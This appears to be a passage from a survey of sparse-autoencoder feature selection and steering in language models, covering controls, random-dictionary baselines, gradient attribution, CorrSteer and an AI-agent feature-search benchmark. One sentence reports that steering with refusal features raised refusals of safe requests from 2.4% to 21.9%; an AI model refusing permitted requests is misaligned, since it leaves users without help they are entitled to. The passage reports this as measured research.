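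They ranked features by how well they predicted errors and low confidence across eight datasets. They then removed those that mainly tracked the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the options or the topic. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 survived all the filters. Finally, they took the best 300 and checked whether each decoder direction pointed towards the correct letter or the strongest wrong one:

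attribution = activation × d · (u_correct − u_wrong)

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, and the two u vectors are the directions the model uses to score the two letters. A feature can be much more active on questions the model gets wrong and still have an attribution near zero, which means it has almost no direct effect on the choice between the two letters. This step left 55 features.

The researchers changed each feature in five ways, from setting it to zero to raising it by four standard deviations, on test questions where it was active. They measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter. When they intervened on the question or the answer options, selected features had somewhat more influence than random features that were active on the same kind of text, moving the margin by 0.187 on average, compared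 with 0.146.

The selected features' influence had no consistent direction. In 41,280 trials with these features, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. In 28,545 trials with random features, 8 wrong answers became right and 13 right answers became wrong. Reordering the options or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the direction of a feature's effect. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones did.

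Large effects were easier to get from less specific features. An adapted version of HalluSAE, another method for finding features associated with errors, selected features that changed the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average. Half of these features were active on more than 58% of the examples, compared with about 0.13% for the audit's own selection. Of the HalluSAE features, 95.5% failed the audit's screen for formatting and similar confounds. The HalluSAE features did not correct significantly more errors either.

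Wrong answers were a difficult target for the audit. A model can get a question wrong because it lacks a fact, misreads the question or is biased towards the letter B, and no single feature is likely to cause all of these. The audit's failure to correct wrong answers is therefore weak evidence about more uniform concepts such as French. But it does show that a feature can pass several filters for confounds and predict a behaviour on new questions, yet be of no use for correcting that behaviour.

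### Steering that changes more than the target

A feature that reliably produces its concept may also cause other changes. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), using sentences they generated from a grammar. Each sentence had four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Controlling the grammar let them vary how often any two properties occurred together in the autoencoders' training data.

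The features looked well separated by the usual measures of detection. Most responded to only one property, although each property was spread over many features, and at least ten were needed to predict it well. Steering should therefore have been selective, so that changing a feature for tense would affect tense without changing sentiment.

To give steering a fair chance, Mueller and colleagues selected features by their estimated effect rather than by their activations. They trained a classifier on the model's last layer to recognise a property, calculated how much a small change in each feature would alter the classifier's output, and steered with the features that would alter it most. These features still generally affected several properties at once, even when the properties had been independent in the autoencoder's training data.

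The features also affected parts of the internal state that did not overlap, so the side effects did not come from two features pushing in the same direction. They presumably arose later in the model. Some may reflect real patterns in language. A model trained on many fantasy stories in the past tense could shift towards the past tense when steered towards fantasy. In that case, the feature could represent fantasy faithfully, and the change of tense would come from what the model has learned about fantasy. But someone who wants to change only the subject area would still get the change of tense.

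Choosing features by hand can remove some side effects of steering. Gerlach steered Gemma 2 9B towards positive sentiment with a difference-of-means direction computed from restaurant reviews. The direction also promoted "delicious" and "tasty", and when asked to describe a colour as a person, the model began with the aroma of freshly baked bread. Gerlach then built a second direction from features and told the judge to reject any that concerned food. With this direction, the model answered the same prompt by describing a calm, thoughtful indigo. Being able to exclude unwanted features is an advantage over using a single opaque direction, though SAELogits presents the evidence as qualitative, and nobody has counted how often it works.

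A feature's effect can also change with the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model says it has no personal thoughts or feelings. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer", asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and steered with the feature at five strengths. If the label described what the feature does, strengthening the feature should not have reduced the number of disclaimers.

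| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At +500, the model often spoke like a philosopher instead, musing about the nature of thought. Much of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary. Lowering a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, the model spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 6%, and the text was almost as varied as normal. Testing a single strength would have revealed only one of these effects.

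It is unclear how common such switches are. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other convincing case, but at the strengths that changed Qwen's style, its text was already too repetitive for the screen to work well. Other features behaved as their labels suggested. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising the top feature from a contrastive ranking brought vocabulary about AI and the mind into 50–80% of answers about soup, engines and tyres, and the text stayed varied. Contrastive rankings can therefore find features with a strong and fairly clean effect on the output.

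Testing one feature at a time can also miss what several do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen lowered three of Qwen's top features, including the one for disclaimers. At a strength of −500, lowering only the top-ranked one left recipes and instructions intact. Lowering all three produced a recipe for "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP" whose ingredients were partly meaningless codes. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers moved the model's internal state just as far in random directions. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers, though they often damaged the text in other ways.

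All three features had ranked highly for talk about consciousness, and nothing in their labels suggested that a soup recipe depended on them.

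## Which controls and alternative methods make an attribution more secure?

The evidence an attribution needs depends on what it claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish weak, moderate and stronger evidence for four kinds of claim about a feature:

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label describes the feature | The label fits selected texts that activate the feature | The label predicts activation on new texts, with and without the concept | The label survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
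| The feature predicts an outcome | A correlation in the data used to find it | Accuracy on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests on other data, baselines with the same labels, checks for confounds and leaks |
| The model uses the feature | The feature is active when the behaviour occurs | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes of meaning in the text, control of reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
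| The feature can control the output | A few selected successes | An improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-tuned alternatives, and tests of robustness and persistence |

A contrastive ranking without further checks provides weak evidence at best for any of these claims.

Better evidence for a label requires testing the feature on texts that weren't used to find it. These should include hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but don't contain it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) describes an AI agent looking for a cat feature. The agent found a candidate with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44.0 and 24.5. The candidate was responding to the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

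A label should also fit its own feature better than it fits others. "Legal language" might predict the activations of a contract feature well, but if it predicts those of fifty other features equally well, it is too broad.

### Editing a feature without damaging the rest

One way to change a feature's activation is to encode the activation vector, change one number, decode the result and put it back into the model. The trouble is that the decoder never reproduces the original vector exactly:

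h = b + Dz + e

The activation vector is h = b + Dz + e, where b is the decoder's constant vector, D holds the decoder directions, z holds the feature activations, and e is the reconstruction error. Replacing h in the model with b + Dz′, where z′ is the edited version of z, changes the feature but also deletes e.

Deleting the autoencoder's reconstruction errors can do a lot of damage. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that these errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in a small model, Pythia-70M, and that removing them from the main state that passes between layers severely disrupted the model. Suppose ablating a French feature and decoding without the error lowers accuracy on French by ten points. If decoding the unedited features the same way lowers it by nine, the feature is responsible for about one point.

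An error-preserving edit avoids this:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Changing a feature's activation from 4 to 0 now subtracts four times its decoder direction and changes nothing else. If z′ equals z, the formula returns h exactly, which is a useful check on the code. Steering by adding a multiple of a decoder direction already has this form, so the problem mainly affects edits that pass through the decoder.

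Keeping the error term e during an ablation can make a feature look less important. This is because e may contain information about the concept that the dictionary missed, which the model can still use. To account for this, Marks and colleagues treat the errors as separate components and measure how much of the effect passes through them.

Even an error-preserving edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model based on work by Makelov and colleagues. The model's state is three numbers (p, q, r), and its output is q + r. The state is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The outputs are therefore 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from r.

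Copying the value of a feature with direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from A to B changes the state on B to (1, 1, 0) and the output to 1, the same as on A. The feature appears to explain the difference, but r is still 0. The feature's value differs between A and B because of p, which the output ignores, while the edit changes the output through q, which is zero on both inputs. Testing p and q separately would have exposed this. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest only that a successful edit can't rule out this behavior, not that trained features generally behave this way.

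### How well would a random dictionary do?

Adding any sufficiently large vector to a model's state changes the output, so a steering result needs a comparison with random features or directions of the same size. To compute their steering score, Tan and colleagues measure how strongly the concept appears in the steered text, then subtract the result for unsteered text or for text steered with a random direction of equal length, whichever is higher.

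Running the same search on a random dictionary tests whether finding a matching feature means much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with one part kept at or near its random starting weights. When the decoder is frozen, each feature's direction stays random. When the encoder is frozen, random weights largely determine which texts activate each feature, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. A "soft-frozen" decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

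These restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on several standard tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on how well machine-written labels predicted activations, and 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying texts using one or a few features. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

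The classification test is the most relevant here because it uses contrastive selection to pick the feature with the largest difference of means, then trains a classifier on it. In one single-feature setting, accuracy was 0.70 for a fully trained autoencoder, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Each of Gemma-2-2B's dictionaries has 73,728 features, so some random detectors were bound to do fairly well by luck.

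Trained features may still be better than random ones. The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, since a direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on the editing test, scoring about 0.6, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had label scores above 0.7.

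An accuracy of 0.70 is also a low standard. On similar classification tasks in another model, Naihin and Stambler's direction-based encoder averaged 0.82 with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A useful control is to run the same search in a frozen-encoder dictionary and report how far the chosen feature beats the best random one.

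They also used artificial data with 3,200 known features to test whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its input well has learned the right features. In the more realistic version of the data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still have no feature for a rare concept.

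Another null comparison randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. A separate language model labelled 100 features per autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

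Features of random models probably get good labels because a given word enters the model as the same vector each time, and random layers don't erase it. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for that word, and a label such as "the word 'river'" is easy to get right. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the labels did little better than chance.

The range of tokens that features responded to did differ between the two kinds of model. Most features in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Trained models may therefore have abstract features, but accurate labels are not evidence of them. The same worry led Ma and colleagues to insert cue words into ordinary text. A researcher could also run the concept search on a random copy of the model.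 If that search finds an equally good "reasoning" feature, the words alone are enough to produce one.

### Ranking features by their effect on an output

Gradient attribution ranks features by their estimated effect on a particular output. Marks and colleagues start with a pair of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number m that summarises the output, in this case the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

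Suppose a feature's activation is a on "The teacher" and a′ on "The teachers". Its effect is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the researcher sets the feature to a′. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every feature. The gradient ∂m/∂a, which is the rate at which m changes with the feature's activation, gives an estimate:

estimated effect = (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

If a feature rises from 1 to 4 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give the estimates for all features at once. Arad and colleagues' output score needs a separate run for each feature.

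For a single pair of prompts, a′ − a is the activation difference that a contrastive score measures. Gradient attribution therefore amounts to contrastive selection weighted by influence on the output. A feature that separates the prompts perfectly gets a score of zero if the output doesn't depend on it.

The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between a and a′. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most components but too low in the earliest layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the two values. When they had no matched pairs, they set a′ to zero, which estimates the effect of ablating the feature.

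In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it.

Marks and colleagues then used the method to repair a biased classifier, in a procedure called SHIFT. They trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender and profession were impossible to tell apart. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The repair had three steps:

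1. Use gradient attribution to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers. This gave 67 features.
2. Inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to profession. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.

Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining on the same biased data raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

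A later reanalysis found that much of this repair came from features for individual words. Ten of the 55 ablated features were in the dictionary for the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined words with their context. Ablating those ten alone gave 85.6% accuracy. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84%, but did worse on the hardest combination of gender and profession (58.5% against 72.3%). Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts, without using any features, gave 93.7% with a classifier on an early layer.

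This is a problem with the test more than with SHIFT. Words like "she" did influence the classifier, and gradient attribution correctly found them. But the task can't show whether the method would work for a concept that isn't identifiable from a short list of words, such as telling the user what they want to hear.

Gradient attribution shares several weaknesses with contrastive selection. The prompts still define the concept, so a poorly matched pair introduces unwanted differences. Each feature is scored separately, so if either of two features is enough to produce an answer, both can have gradients near zero. The dictionary may lack the right feature. And a large effect on "are" doesn't show whether a feature represents plural nouns or something else that matters for the verb, so someone still has to interpret the feature.

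### Correlating features with success

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) selects features by correlating their activations with whether the model answers questions correctly. It uses each feature's maximum activation over the tokens generated in an answer, and steers with the top feature from each layer. A stricter version keeps only the features that improve performance on validation questions.

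They present this as a method that needs no contrastive dataset. But when answers are simply right or wrong, the ranking within a layer is exactly the ranking by Cohen's d, with correct answers as the concept prompts and wrong answers as the contrastive prompts. If half the answers are correct, the correlation is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

which always rises with d. CorrSteer is therefore contrastive selection with two useful changes: it reads activations while the model is producing its answer, and it tests the selected features by intervention. That test removes a lot. On a harder multiple-choice exam, MMLU-Pro, only 5 of the 31 features selected for Llama 3.1 8B survived it.

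The method is also subject to the same confounds. If a model does better on biology than on law, features for biology will correlate with correct answers. Cho and colleagues checked for one confound, the format of the answer, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Steering raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%. After they removed 11 features for punctuation, code and similar things, steering with the remaining 14, which had labels such as medicine and mathematics, still raised accuracy to 55.1%.

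The paper's conclusion that most of the gain didn't come from formatting is doubtful, because another of its baselines, which forced the unsteered model to answer A, B, C or D, reached 55.4%. The "semantic" features may have helped mainly by getting the model to give a valid answer, whatever their labels.

The null comparisons are less informative than they look. Steering with random features gave 6.3% accuracy, and steering with features selected using shuffled labels gave 6.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these interventions must have stopped the model from answering properly. A fairer control would use random features at strengths that still let the model give valid answers.

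Steering experiments also need to measure side effects. In one run, steering with refusal features raised refusals of harmful requests from 46.4% to 60.4%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 2.4% to 21.9%, so at least part of the effect was a general tendency to refuse.

### Are features needed for a known concept?

Anyone with concept prompts and contrastive prompts can also work without a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe can detect the concept, and a difference-of-means direction can steer the model towards it.

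For detection, Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that features brought no gain over raw activations across 113 classification tasks. Classifiers that pool features over a whole text can look better than a probe that sees only the last token, but this advantage shrank when the probe could also use every token. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a more favourable study of feature classifiers used last-token baselines, but warn that this may not explain the whole disagreement because the two studies differed in other ways.

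For steering, the survey compares published results from CLaS-Bench, which tests whether a method can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a given language. The score, averaged over 32 languages, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, raw activations | 84.5 |
| Prompting in English | 67.7 |
| Direction from a linear probe, raw activations | 48.6 |
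| Difference of means, features | 42.3 |
| Direction from principal component analysis | 15.1 |

Raw activations scored twice as high as the features with nominally the same method. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this shows an advantage for the whole procedure and doesn't establish that the dictionary caused the gap. Feature dictionaries were available for only five layers, and the best settings used layer 20 for raw activations and layer 25 for features.

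The choice of layers probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since one of the five dictionaries was for layer 20. Lost reconstruction error can't explain it either, because the feature method added the error back. Strength might, since both methods used a strength of 5, but that value doesn't necessarily produce equally large changes in both. The probe's score shows that working with raw activations doesn't guarantee success.

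The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the aim is to predict something known, and including raw directions when the aim is control. I expect that to be enough for many of the searches described so far, including the search for French, unless the researcher specifically needs a feature to inspect or edit.

Features have a clearer advantage for finding concepts that nobody knew to look for, which is the use Peng and colleagues recommend. A probe for gender needs gender labels, and deleting gendered words requires suspecting that gender is the problem. SHIFT requires neither, because the reviewer reads the influential features and can notice an unexpected one. Marks and colleagues did know about the gender bias when they judged their features, so a blind test would be stronger evidence of this advantage. Once a feature has suggested a new concept, a researcher can label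 some texts for that concept and use a probe to check it.

### Can AI agents do the search?

Designing good contrasts takes judgement, and Tan and colleagues tested whether AI agents have it. Ten agents each searched for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese, job postings and descriptions of clinical symptoms, in dictionaries of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each agent could write its own texts, see which features they activated and measure candidate features before submitting one feature per concept.

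The benchmark uses three scores to compare each submission with a reference feature chosen by experts. *Rank* measures how prominent the feature is among all active features, scaled so that the expert's feature scores 100. *Activation* is 2 × AUC − 1, as a percentage, on unseen texts that include hard negatives. *Steering* measures the gain over unsteered text and random directions.

| | Best agent | Expert features |
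|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Activation | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that detect a concept, but much worse at finding features for steering. This gap may reflect the limits of selecting by activation as much as the agents' ability, although Tan and colleagues attribute it to the agents. The agents could see only activations during the search and could not try steering, while some of the expert features came from a public set of steering presets.

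A good choice can also get a low rank score. The Portuguese feature chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0), but it scored only 4 for rank because its activations were small. A difference of means similarly favours features that happen to have large activations.

Other failures were clearly the agents' fault. Claude Opus 5 sensibly compared matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, tested its candidate on a medical history without any symptoms. It dismissed the resulting activation of 70.3 as negligible and submitted the feature anyway.
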